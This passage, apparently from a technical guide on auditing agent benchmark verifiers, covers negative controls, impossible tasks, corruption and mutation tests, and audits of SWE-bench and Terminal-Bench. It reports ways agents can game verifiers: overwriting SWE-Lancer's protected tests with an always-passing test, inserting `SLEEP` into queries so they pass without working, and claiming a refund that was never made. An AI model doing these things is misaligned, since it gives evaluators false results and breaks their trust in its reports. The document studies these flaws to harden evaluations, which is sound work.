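The refund task has no placeholder, but the shop's software could easily create one. Suppose it opens a draft refund whenever a customer registers a return, with the order number filled in, an amount of $0 and no destination. A verifier that only checked whether order A101 had a refund would pass an agent that left the draft untouched. The full state check would fail that agent, because the reference solution's refund has a nonzero amount and a card as its destination.

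### Claiming success without doing the work

In a claims-only run, the agent reports work it hasn't done. For the refund task, the evaluator runs the reference solution without its second step, the refund. The agent looks up the order and tells the customer, "I have refunded $80 to your card ending in 4242." The message check passes and the state check fails, so the verdict is a fail.

The claims-only run can find faults that the no-op misses. Suppose the state check always passes because the harness compares the reference solution with itself, a fault Chen's audit found in τ-bench. A no-op run of the refund task would still fail because it has no message, so the evaluator would see nothing unusual. The claims-only run would pass, which would reveal the fault. Recording the result of each check separately also helps, because when two checks should both reject a run, a fault in one can go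 unnoticed if the evaluator looks only at the final verdict.

To build such runs for τ²-Bench, Zhang and colleagues took a real agent's run and removed the last call that changed the database. In one banking task, a customer wants to know whether she qualifies for a rebate on her card's annual fee, and the agent has to verify her identity. In the original run, the agent gets her date of birth and address from her and logs the verification in the database. The control keeps the conversation and removes only the logging call and its result. The official verifier rejected the control, but one written by OpenCode accepted it because that verifier allowed a date of birth in the conversation to substitute for the database record.

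Under Veritas's instructions, if comparing the database before and after the run can settle whether a requirement was met, that comparison takes precedence over anything in the transcript. The transcript counts only for things the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent answered the customer's question.

Evidence outside the conversation can be just as easy to produce without doing the work. CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications, includes attacks that make a database pause and infer its contents from the delay. The verifier originally looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database's log. Zhu and colleagues point out that the command can appear in the log without having run, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. They report that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%. A claims-only control for this task would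 be a query that contains `SLEEP` but causes no delay.

Agents can also make false claims by accident. In one case from *OfficePrism*, an agent had to change a setting on a user's mail account. It chose the right account and the right tool but passed the text "False" where the setting needed the logical value false. The result looked correct to the user, and only the type of the stored value was wrong. In many programming languages, any text that isn't empty counts as true, so this mistake can turn on a setting the agent meant to turn off. A state check that converts everything to text before comparing would miss the error. Evaluators can test for this with a run that stores the refund as the text "80.00" instead of a number, which is both a near-miss and a false claim.

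### Making the task impossible

The controls so far are fixed candidates. An evaluator can also change the task so that no correct attempt can pass, then let a real agent work on it. If the agent passes anyway, something other than a correct solution satisfied the verifier.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, did this for coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. They left the task statements alone and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, change the tests in one of two ways:

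- A *one-off* change alters the expected result of a single test. In one LiveCodeBench problem, the agent writes a function that counts numbers with certain properties. The right count for one of the test inputs is 2, and the changed test expects 3.
- A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different result, so the tests contradict each other as well as the task statement.

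Agents can read and edit the tests, but they are instructed not to edit them, to follow the task statement over the tests, and to stop if the two conflict. An agent that follows these instructions will fail the tests, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as a violation of the specification. By contrast, an agent passes the "impossible" tasks in τ-bench by refusing the request.

For the refund task, a one-off change would make the state check expect a refund of $88 while the task statement still asks for $80. An agent can pass this version by finding the expected amount and copying it, or by making a mistake that happens to match. A conflicting change would require a single refund whose amount is both $80 and $88. No database can satisfy that requirement, so a pass means that the verifier or harness is faulty, or that the agent interfered with it.

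SWE-Lancer had a fault of this kind. It kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace them with a test that always passes, without needing the password. An agent could have replaced contradictory tests just as easily, so a pass on an impossible version of a task would have revealed the fault. But an agent that never tried to overwrite the tests would fail the impossible version, and the fault would stay hidden. Zhong and colleagues designed their benchmark of impossible tasks mainly to measure how often agents exploit tests, and a low pass rate on it may reflect well-behaved agents more than a secure verifier.

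### Controls that fail for the wrong reason

The changed tests need checking too. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran them on the original fix and on an empty patch, both of which should fail. They removed any changed tests that either patch passed, which was 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They also dropped tasks whose original fix failed in their environment. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. They did not check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version because those have no standard solutions.

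Many of the remaining SWE-bench tasks were faulty. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used ImpossibleBench to study how training affects a model's behaviour. They first looked for changed test files that no longer worked, counting a file as broken if, unlike the original, it didn't compile, stopped with an undefined-name error, or lacked a file that the original adds.

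| Tasks | Version | Total | Excluded as broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One-off | 348 | 54 | 16% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | 348 | 66 | 19% |
| LiveCodeBench | One-off | 103 | 1 | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | 103 | 1 | 1% |

The earlier check couldn't find these files because it only tested whether both patches failed. A test file that doesn't compile fails every patch, including the original fix and the empty patch. The failure comes from the compile error rather than the contradiction the evaluator planted, but it looks like the result of a valid negative control.

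Broken tasks probably make the pass rate look too low. If agents never pass them, removing the 54 broken one-off tasks raises the measured rate by about 18% (348/294), and removing the 66 conflicting ones raises it by about 23%. The direction of this error isn't certain, though, because an agent that can edit the tests could repair a broken file and pass.

A better check is to see which tests fail. The original fix should fail only the changed test, whereas a file that doesn't compile fails every test. For a one-off change, the evaluator can also write a solution that is wrong in exactly the way the changed test requires, and confirm that it passes. In the refund task, this solution would refund $88.

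Neither step will find a supposedly impossible task that can in fact be solved. In one of Zhong and colleagues' published examples, from the astronomy software library Astropy, the task is to correct an error message that names the wrong missing attribute. The original test looks for `random_attr` in the message, and the added test looks for `prop`. But the testing tool accepts a match anywhere in the message, so a message that mentions both names would pass both tests, and it could reasonably count as a correct fix. The original fix fails the added test only because its message doesn't mention `prop`. To find cases like this, someone has to read the changed tests and try to think of a correct solution that passes them.

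## Corrupting a correct solution

In a corruption test, the evaluator applies fixed rules to a passing solution to produce candidates that each contain one deliberate error. If the verifier passes a candidate, the evaluator knows which error the verifier can't detect. However, some changes leave the solution correct, so a candidate the evaluator treats as wrong may actually be right.

### Mutation testing

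Software engineers check their tests this way and call it mutation testing. An engineer makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the tests on the altered program, called a mutant. The mutant is killed if at least one test fails and survives if they all pass. If a mutant survives, the tests would miss the same bug if a programmer introduced it by accident. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding any that behave exactly like the original program.

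Real bugs are often bigger than one changed symbol. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that small ones are still worth planting because of the coupling effect, which means that tests that find simple errors will in many cases also find much more complicated ones. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues add the assumption that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program that is correct or close to it. Both ideas are about programs that people write, and how far they apply to agents depends on how much the planted errors resemble the agents' own.

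In agent evaluation, the reference solution takes the place of the program and the verifier takes the place of the tests. A reference solution can be a list of tool calls, a patch, a script or a folder of files, so the evaluator needs different corruption operators for different tasks.

### The procedure

1. Take a candidate that passes, usually the reference solution, and confirm that it still passes in the environment where the test will run.
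2. Copy it and apply one corruption operator to the copy, in one place.
3. Let the harness grade the damaged copy, and record the result of each check as well as the verdict.
4. Start again from the undamaged candidate for every other operator and every other place where it applies.
5. Adjudicate every damaged candidate that passes. If it violates a requirement of the task, the verifier has made a false accept. If it doesn't, the corruption was harmless and the candidate is an equivalent variant.
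6. Count the candidates that are truly wrong, and work out what share of them the verifier rejected. This is the detection rate.

In the refund task, the evaluator has to corrupt a copy of the reference solution, because an error in the original would carry over into the expected database and wrong refunds would pass.

Seven corruptions of the refund solution give these results:

| Corruption | State check | Message check | Verdict | Is the candidate wrong? |
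|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $88 instead of $80 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Refund to card 7731 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| Send no message | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Say "$88" in the message | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Say "$800" in the message | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Name card 7731 in the message | Pass | Pass | Pass | Debatable |
| Skip the order lookup | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |

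Every rejection came from a single check, so unlike a no-op run, these candidates test each check separately.

The verifier rejected four of the seven candidates, or 57%, but its detection rate is higher because the candidate that skips the lookup still completes the task. Skipping the lookup makes no difference to the database, and the customer still gets the right refund and message. An agent that did this would have had to guess the card number, but the task asks only for the refund and the message. At most six candidates are therefore wrong, and the verifier caught four of them, or at least 67%.

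The wrong card in the message is harder to judge. The task statement requires the agent to report the amount and doesn't mention the card, so a literal reader would accept the message. But a customer who reads it will look for the money in the wrong account. If the evaluator decides this candidate is acceptable, the detection rate rises to four out of five, or 80%. If the evaluator decides it's wrong, the requirement to name the correct card should go into the task statement as well as the verifier, or agents will fail for breaking a rule nobody gave them.

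### Operators for patches, tool calls and files

Zhang and colleagues used the most varied set of corruptions so far in their audit of official verifiers for several kinds of task. In τ²-Bench, where the reference solution is a sequence of tool calls, they made near-misses by removing one call or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. For SWE-bench Verified, they dropped one added line from the reference patch. For DeepSWE, they removed one hunk (a continuous block of changes within a patch) at a time.

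The reference solutions in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science are scripts. Zhang and colleagues either cut the script before running it or ran it in full and damaged one of the files that it produced:

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cut script | Runs only the first three quarters of the script |
| Dropped line | Removes the last line that has an effect |
| Scaled number | Multiplies the first number in a file by 1.1 |
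| Missing record | Deletes a field or record |
| Cut file | Keeps the first 90% of a file |
| Flipped condition | Changes the first `>=`, `<=`, `==` or `True` in a program to `>`, `<`, `!=` or `False` |
| Emptied file | Deletes everything in a file |
| Number times ten | Multiplies a number, or a whole array, by 10 (Terminal-Bench-Science only) |

Software chose the file operators by file type, and each task received at most three damaged files. Zhang and colleagues did not read the tests before choosing what to damage, so these generic operators take little work to apply to a new benchmark, but much of the damage can affect things that don't matter.

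### Which corruptions passed

On τ²-Bench, the verifiers for 89 of the 146 tasks passed every test, accepting the reference solution and two harmless variants of it and rejecting the no-op and every near-miss. On another 24 tasks, the no-op passed the database comparison. On the remaining 33, the verifier rejected the no-op but accepted at least one near-miss, so running only the no-op would not have revealed the fault. The verifiers for these 33 tasks rejected an average of 53% of a task's near-misses.

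Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent that skips a required step or gets an argument slightly wrong passes about half the time. That applies only to the 33 tasks, which were grouped together because at least one near-miss had passed on each. Averaged over all 122 tasks on which the no-op fails, the detection rate is (89 × 100% + 33 × 53%) / 122, or about 87%. Both figures weight every near-miss equally, but agents surely make some of these mistakes more often than others. Harmless corruptions like the skipped lookup could explain some of the misses, but Zhang and colleagues adjudicated unexpected verdicts on this benchmark by hand, which should have removed most of these cases.

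The tests in SWE-bench Verified did better. Zhang and colleagues could build a damaged patch, with one line dropped, for 131 of the 140 tasks they selected. The tests rejected all of these patches, except on the two tasks with unstable verdicts. Dropping one line is a weak check, though, and they cite an earlier audit that found 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks had tests that accepted wrong patches.

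DeepSWE had the most surprising result. Its verifiers were written by hand to accept any program with the requested behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest official verifiers they examined. Yet on 36 of the 106 tasks they could test, at least one patch with a missing hunk got full marks.

The 34% is the share of tasks where at least one hunk can be removed unnoticed, not a false-accept rate. A long patch has many hunks, so a task can be among the 36 even if its verifier catches nine removals out of ten. In some of the 36, the missed removal may also be harmless. Zhang and colleagues say that a patch without one of its hunks is incomplete by construction, but it is certain to be incomplete only relative to the reference, and the missing hunk could hold a safeguard or a tidier layout that the task never asked for. They had the same problem when removing single lines.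 A patch with one line missing got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was a comment or documentation, so they reported only the result for hunks.

### Harmless corruptions

The results for the two terminal benchmarks show how much adjudication can change the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues made 133 damaged candidates from the reference solutions of 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. At face value, a third of damaged solutions pass.

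Fifteen of the 44 had the same effect as the undamaged reference. The cut had removed nothing, or only a command that prints a message, a check that a file exists, or the marker that ends a block of text. Zhang and colleagues inspected the other 29 by hand and judged that 19 still met every requirement of the task and that 10, on six tasks, violated a requirement that the tests don't check.

| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
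|---|---|---|
| Damaged candidates | 133 | 146 |
| Rejected by the official tests | 89 | 100 |
| Accepted: same effect as the reference | 15 | 18 |
| Accepted: different, but still correct | 19 | 23 |
| Accepted: wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Detection rate before adjudication | 67% | 68% |
| Detection rate after adjudication | 90% | 95% |

If *n* is the number of damaged candidates, *a* the number the tests accept and *h* the number of accepted candidates that are harmless, the detection rate is (*n* − *a*)/(*n* − *h*). For Terminal-Bench, this is (133 − 44)/(133 − 34) = 89/99. The false-accept rate is therefore 10/99, or about 10%. Including the harmless candidates would raise it to 44/133, or about 33%.

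The formula assumes that all 89 rejected candidates were wrong, but Zhang and colleagues didn't check this, because they adjudicated only the candidates that passed. If 9 of the 89 were actually correct, 10 of the 90 wrong candidates would have passed, for a false-accept rate of 11%. The rate would change little, but the tests would have rejected 9 correct solutions, and the audit would have counted those rejections as successes. An evaluator can catch this by adjudicating a random sample of the rejections.

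Changes to a program's conditions were especially likely to be harmless. On Terminal-Bench, the tests accepted six of the seven candidates with a flipped condition. In the Terminal-Bench-Science task about locating damage in a metal plate, the operator changed `slope <= 0.0` to `slope < 0.0`. The two versions differ only when the slope is exactly zero, and the changed program still found the damage on all seven test plates. Harmless changes have always been a problem for mutation testing, and the problem has no general solution because no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same.

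A surviving mutant doesn't have to be identical in behaviour to be harmless. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) sorts survivors by cause in a setting where each program comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, and a mutant dies if the proof no longer holds. Out of 492 mutants that compiled, 96 survived:

- 32 made the program reject more than it should. The specification allowed this because it only required the program never to accept anything wrong.
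- 25 were in components whose output another component checks.
- 19 were in example functions with no specification of their result, or with one that the mutant still satisfied.
- 10 behaved the same as the original.
- 5 changed a starting value that the specification left open.
- 5 affected how the program reports its verdict, which the proof didn't cover.

The last five, together with six handwritten mutants, exposed a real gap, and the developers extended the proof to close it. An AI agent did the sorting by reading the code, with a partial check against another program, so the counts are approximate. Still, they suggest that a raw survival rate of 20% is a poor guide to the number of serious gaps. As with the refund message with the wrong card, many of the survivors changed the behaviour, and someone had to decide whether the specification should forbid the change.

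### Writing near-misses from the verifier's code

A generic operator finds a fault in a verifier only by luck, but someone who has read the verifier can design corruptions to expose it. In the refund task, the code searches the message for the characters "$80", which suggests trying "$800" because it contains the same characters. Multiplying the amount by 1.1 gives "$88", which doesn't contain them and so misses the fault.

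Zhang and colleagues took this approach with Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in which each task has its own evaluation program. They used a language model to audit 82 tasks, with about 43,000 lines of evaluation code. The model read each program and listed its decision boundaries, the points where a small change in a candidate should change the verdict. For each boundary, it wrote a near-miss just on the wrong side and an equivalent variant just on the right side. It also reported defects it suspected from reading the code.

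A model that goes looking for defects will report many that aren't there, so each suspected defect had to get through several steps:

1. The file and line that the auditor cited had to exist and contain the code it described. Of 723 reports, 715 passed.
2. A second model, which saw only the report and the code, tried to refute it. It could argue, for instance, that the auditor had misread the code, that another check would catch the error first, or that the behaviour was intended. Any doubt counted as a refutation. This left 158 reports.
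3. Where a report could be turned into a concrete solution, Zhang and colleagues ran that solution through the real evaluation program. They did this for 70 reports and confirmed 36, which means that the wrong solution scored as the auditor had predicted.

Of the other 34, two were mistaken, one didn't run, and 31 were inconclusive because there was no working reference solution. The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks. The number of affected tasks rises to 62 if we include reports that survived refutation but weren't executed.

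The 27 is probably an undercount. Of the runs that gave a clear answer, 36 out of 38 supported the auditor, so many of the reports that Zhang and colleagues couldn't execute are likely to be right too. The second model was also strict. It rejected most reports because it considered the behaviour intended or the severity exaggerated, which are matters of judgement, and only 4% because the auditor had misread code or invented numbers. However, 27 out of 82 is the share of tasks where a determined search found at least one fault, so it can't be compared directly with the 10% false-accept rate on Terminal-Bench.

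Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 were of evaluation programs that are too lenient. One task asks the agent to clean and reorganise a set of business records. The evaluation program compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. A solution that deleted a record would probably have failed, because one of the totals would have changed. In another task, the agent analyses how long patients survive, and the evaluation program searches the agent's script for five patterns of text. One line of code that never runs can contain all five, and a solution that replaces the survival times with random numbers passes.

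Reading the verifier is less helpful for finding requirements that it ignores completely, because it has no code for them. The evaluator can find these by starting from the task statement instead. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out long proposals for changes to large software systems, alters a section of the proposal and has a language model rewrite the reference solution to match. The result is a complete, plausible program that does something the original proposal rules out. The program must also keep the existing behaviour that the older tests cover, so that it can't fail just because it broke something else. Model judges and human experts then removed candidates that still complied with the original proposal, leaving 1,688.

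The benchmark's original tests caught 61% of these candidates, and an improved set caught 96%. The builders had already removed harmless candidates, so if the reviewers were right, neither figure needs the kind of correction that Terminal-Bench needed.

Mutants can also show how much testing is enough. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes a tool that grades programming assignments by running the student's code and the teacher's solution on random inputs and comparing the results. The tool makes mutants of the teacher's solution and uses them to work out how many random inputs it needs to distinguish wrong programs from right ones. Teachers can add their own wrong programs, and sometimes have to switch off a mutant.

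If an evaluator repairs a verifier until it catches every corruption in a set, that set can no longer measure how good the verifier is, because the repairs were made to catch those corruptions. The evaluator needs a fresh set to measure the repaired verifier.

### How small an error the verifier can detect

Most of the file operators have a fixed strength. Multiplying a number by 1.1 tests whether the verifier detects a 10% error, but not whether it detects a 1% error. If the refund verifier rounded amounts to the nearest dollar before comparing them, it would reject $88 but accept $80.40. Evaluators can find where the verdict changes by applying the same corruption in several sizes, for example $80.01, $80.40, $80.80 and $88.

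Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, did this for 3,000 tasks built from existing scientific software. In each task, the agent sees some of a program's inputs and outputs and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The verifier runs the new program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with the original's. Most decimal numbers may differ by up to a set tolerance, typically one part in 10,000.

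In each of 2,315 outputs, Li and colleagues changed one number by 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 1.01, 1.1, 2 and 10 times the tolerance. The verifier accepted every change up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every change from 1.01 times upwards. This confirms that the code applies its tolerance correctly, but it can't show that the tolerance is the right one, because the tolerance also decided which changes counted as wrong. A verifier that allows errors of one part in 10,000 is too loose for an engineer who needs results accurate to one part in a million, but it would still get a perfect score on this test. Labelling the changes as right or wrong independently of the tolerance would mean asking someone who uses the results how large an error they can accept.

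Li and colleagues also made corruptions that change many values at once but keep them consistent with one another. They replaced one setting in a hidden input with a value from the public examples, then ran the original program on the modified input. The output has the right format and is what an agent would produce if its program ignored that setting. The refund task has a similar near-miss, in which the agent carries out all three steps for order A102. It refunds $80 for the blender to card 7731, which was used to pay for that order, and tells the customer so. A verifier that checked only that the amount was $80 and that the card matched the order would accept this refund.

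The verifier rejected all 28,808 wrong outputs in this suite, including 9,901 in which the program ignored a setting. But Li and colleagues got this result after using the same suite to tune the verifier, adjusting its tolerances for audio and map data and strengthening its comparison of three-dimensional shapes.

They then froze the verifier and tested it on 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks, using operators they had tried on other tasks. It accepted 3 of the 800 wrong outputs (0.4%) and rejected 6 of the 400 correct ones (1.5%). Two of the three false accepts were tiny changes to the output of a circuit simulation, within the tolerance the verifier allows. The third was a distorted shape.

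To check whether the labels were accurate enough to measure error rates this low, two people judged 200 of the cases without seeing the labels or the verifier's decisions. After settling their differences, they disagreed with 4 of the labels, or 2%. The verifier had disagreed with the labels in 9 of 1,200 cases, or 0.75%. The labels' estimated error rate was therefore higher than the rate the audit had measured for the verifier, and a disagreement between the two could easily be due to a wrong label.

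The verifier accepted 2 of 100 wrong outputs and rejected 2 of 100 correct ones, as measured against the human judgements. This is the most trustworthy of the three results, but two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Half of the bad labels came from 8 of the 100 tasks, which Li and colleagues had flagged in advance as risky, so human checking is most useful on tasks like those.

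### Errors in the middle of a long task

The corruptions above mostly damage what an agent leaves behind. In a task with dozens of steps, an agent can also get an intermediate value wrong and then do every later step correctly with it. To imitate this, the evaluator changes an intermediate value in the reference solution and lets the remaining steps run.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, applied this method to long office and household workflows on a simulated personal computer. They wrote each workflow as a graph of operations, recorded the correct value at every step, and placed small verifiers at many of the steps and at the end. Their software then changed one intermediate value at a time, for instance by shifting a date by a week, scaling an amount, leaving out a fee or swapping a name, and ran the rest of the workflow. They counted a change as caught if a later verifier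 failed, or if the final outputs or stored data differed from those of the correct run.

| What happened | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier at a later step failed | 4,711 | 26% |
| The final verifier failed | 823 | 5% |
| Only the comparison with the correct run showed a difference | 6,394 | 36% |
| Nothing noticed the change | 5,929 | 33% |
| Total | 17,857 | 100% |

Many of the 5,929 unnoticed changes were probably harmless, because the final outputs and stored data in all of these runs matched the correct run. An agent can misread a price while comparing two shops, for example, and still buy from the cheaper one. Hu and colleagues didn't separate the harmless changes from the real misses, so the total shouldn't be read as a count of false accepts.

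The 6,394 changes in the row above are more worrying for anyone who relies on the verifiers alone, because every verifier accepted a result that differed from the correct one. Some of these changes may be harmless too, since a workflow can have more than one acceptable result, but a difference in the final data is at least a reason to inspect them. If all of them were wrong, the verifiers would have caught 5,534 of the 11,928 changes that any check detected, or 46%.

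Hu and colleagues kept a workflow only if its verifiers caught at least half of the changes, and 327 of 417 workflows met this standard. Since harmless changes count against a workflow, the rule can discard one whose verifiers work well but whose steps produce many values that nothing later depends on. It can also keep a workflow in which nearly half of the changes are real errors that the verifiers missed.

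Many of the original verifiers compared values from the run with one another and not with a known answer, a weakness that the changes were well suited to expose. For the refund task, a verifier of this type would check that the amount in the customer's message equals the amount in the refunds table. If the agent misreads the price as $88 and then refunds and reports that amount, the check passes. Of the 135 final verifiers that Hu and colleagues started with, 76 referred only to values computed during the run.

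Hu and colleagues fixed this by freezing the verifiers, replacing the intermediate values that a verifier refers to with the correct values from the reference run. The verifier still reads the final result from the agent's run, but it calculates the expected result from these fixed values. In the refund task, it would compare both the message and the refunds table with $80. Without freezing or the comparison with the correct run, only 3 of the 417 workflows would have met the standard, and the typical workflow's verifiers would have caught none of its changes. The two safeguards were removed together, so the drop doesn't show how much each one contributed.

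## Correct solutions that the verifier rejects

A verifier that fails every candidate has a 100% detection rate on negative controls, because it rejects the no-op run, the false claim and every corruption. Replaying the reference solution exposes this verifier, but doesn't expose one that passes only the reference. Suppose the refund verifier compared the agent's whole transcript with the reference's, character by character. It would pass the reference and reject all seven corruptions of the refund solution, including the "$800" message that the actual verifier accepts. It would score better than the actual verifier on these tests, but it would fail nearly every real agent, since few would word the message to the customer exactly as the reference does.

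To catch a verifier that rejects correct solutions, the evaluator needs equivalent variants, which are correct solutions that differ from the reference. Milder versions of this fault are common in published benchmarks and even more common in verifiers that language models write.

### Building equivalent variants

The evaluator starts from the reference solution and changes something the task leaves open. The easiest change is to add a read-only step, such as looking up a second order. Another is to swap two independent steps. The evaluator can also vary spelling and format, for example by writing an amount as "80 dollars" or reordering the fields in a data file. For a model judge, the equivalent change is a paraphrase. The most useful variant is usually a solution that someone else wrote from the task statement alone, because it will differ in ways the evaluator wouldn't think to try. It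 also takes the most work, but an evaluator who has already commissioned one to check the reference can reuse it here.

Here are two variants for the refund task:

1. After looking up order A101, the agent also calls `get_order("A102")`. It then issues the refund and sends the message as in the reference.
2. The agent carries out the three steps of the reference. The customer thanks it, and it replies, "You're welcome. Have a good day!"

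The first variant passes because reading an order doesn't change the database. The second fails because the message check looks for "$80" only in the agent's last message, which is now a pleasantry. Many real conversations end like this, so the verifier would fail many agents that did everything right. The reference solution doesn't expose the problem because it stops right after reporting the refund. An evaluator could fix the check by searching all of the agent's messages, but then an agent could pass by mentioning $80 before the refund and promising a different amount afterwards. It makes sense to rerun the negative controls after loosening a check.

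Zhang and colleagues ran harmless variants, such as ones with an extra read-only call, on 146 τ²-Bench tasks, and no verifier rejected any of them. This is only weak evidence that the verifiers accept all correct runs, because they mostly compare databases and an extra read can't change a database. Rewording the agent's messages would be a harder test for tasks where the verifier searches those messages for required text.

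*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection, with 1,344 variants for 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. 840 variants change only the presentation, and 504 use a different implementation or sequence of steps. Yin and colleagues labelled each variant as correct, based on the task's requirements and the change they had made, before running any verifier on it. This order matters because labels taken from the verifier under test could not reveal its errors. They then compared the labels with the results of the benchmarks' own verifiers and settled disagreements by going back to the requirements.

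### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Agents routinely produce equivalent variants of a correct solution without prompting. If a capable agent keeps failing a task, people can read the tests to see whether the tests would reject a correct solution.

OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that it had itself put together in 2024 by having engineers filter out faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks (out of 500) that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any issue they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82 of the 138:

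- On 49 tasks, the tests demand a particular implementation. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses another one fails with an import error. OpenAI calls these tests narrow.
- On 26 tasks, the tests check for things the description doesn't ask for. One description reports a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. OpenAI calls these tests wide.
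- On 7 tasks, the problem didn't fit either category.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then conducted two reviews of the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers looked at each task.

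| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| How OpenAI chose them | o3 often failed them | An automated filter flagged them |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59% | 70%, 87% |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27%, 34% |

The 59% figure is a poor estimate of the fault rate across SWE-bench Verified, because faulty tasks are overrepresented among those that a good model keeps failing. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, are faulty. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. o3 consistently passed those tasks, so their tests accept some solutions, but they may reject unusual correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

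Even this minimum is higher than Epoch AI's estimate that roughly 5% to 10% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified are invalid. Epoch AI noted that its figure would move towards the lower end if it used a looser criterion or gave more weight to conventions that an expert in the project would know. Different standards for what an engineer can reasonably infer could account for much of the gap.

The estimate for SWE-bench Pro, about 30%, applies to the whole public set because the filter examined every task, but it leaves out any faulty tasks that the filter missed. On the other hand, the reviewers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and "not broken" wasn't the most common human label for any of them. Either the filter was very accurate or the reviewers expected to find faults. Including some tasks that the filter had cleared would have helped to show which explanation was right.

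The 30% figure is not a false-reject rate either, because OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests are too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault on 4% of all tasks, and the engineers on 9%. Without these tasks, the totals are 23% and 25%, so the two reviews agree more closely on the share of tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions.

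Agents can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best models pass 80.3% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, but a model can also guess or remember a hidden requirement. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's later history. A test that accepts only the original developers' design favours models that saw that design in training. False rejects can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as lower their scores.

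OpenAI had reasons to find faults in the benchmarks, since such faults make its models' failures look less serious. But it had also built one of the benchmarks and recommended the other, and it retracted that recommendation after the second audit.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Neither audit measured how much repairing the tasks would change the scores. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this for Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software*. They combined users' reports, records of agents' attempts, replays of the reference solutions and reviews by language models, and the benchmark's maintainers decided which repairs to accept. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

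They sort the defects into three overlapping categories. On 16 tasks, the instruction and the verifier disagreed. On 12, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website. On 8, the environment didn't provide enough time, memory or other resources. Counting the parts of each task that they changed gives a more detailed picture:

| Part repaired | Tasks |
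|---|---|
| Instruction | 11 |
| Verifier's tests | 11 |
| Reference solution | 8 |
| Software environment | 7 |
| Limits on time, memory or processors | 9 |

Different controls find different defects. A changed package usually breaks the reference solution, so replaying that solution will detect the change. If the tests enforce a rule that the instruction doesn't state, the reference will normally follow the rule and pass, and only an equivalent variant that breaks the rule will expose the defect. A replay also finds a resource limit that is too tight for the reference, but not one that leaves enough memory for the reference and too little for another valid method. Evaluators should therefore run their variants under the same limits as the agents.

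Disagreements between the instruction and the verifier had the largest effect. On five tasks, the pass rate across the tested agents rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, and these tasks account for 63% of all the change in pass rates. Buchanan and colleagues attribute the gains to repairs centred on the verifier. This is clearest for `polyglot-c-py` and `polyglot-rust-c`, where they changed only the tests and the pass rates rose from 5% to 80% and 67%, respectively. On the other three tasks, they changed the instruction, and on two of those they also changed the resource limits. They didn't change the tests for one of the three, `torch-tensor-parallelism`, so changes to the verifier can't explain all the gains.

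Some repairs lowered the pass rate. In `overfull-hbox`, the verifier had been accepting wrong outputs because a broken build had left it without the correct answer to compare them with. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

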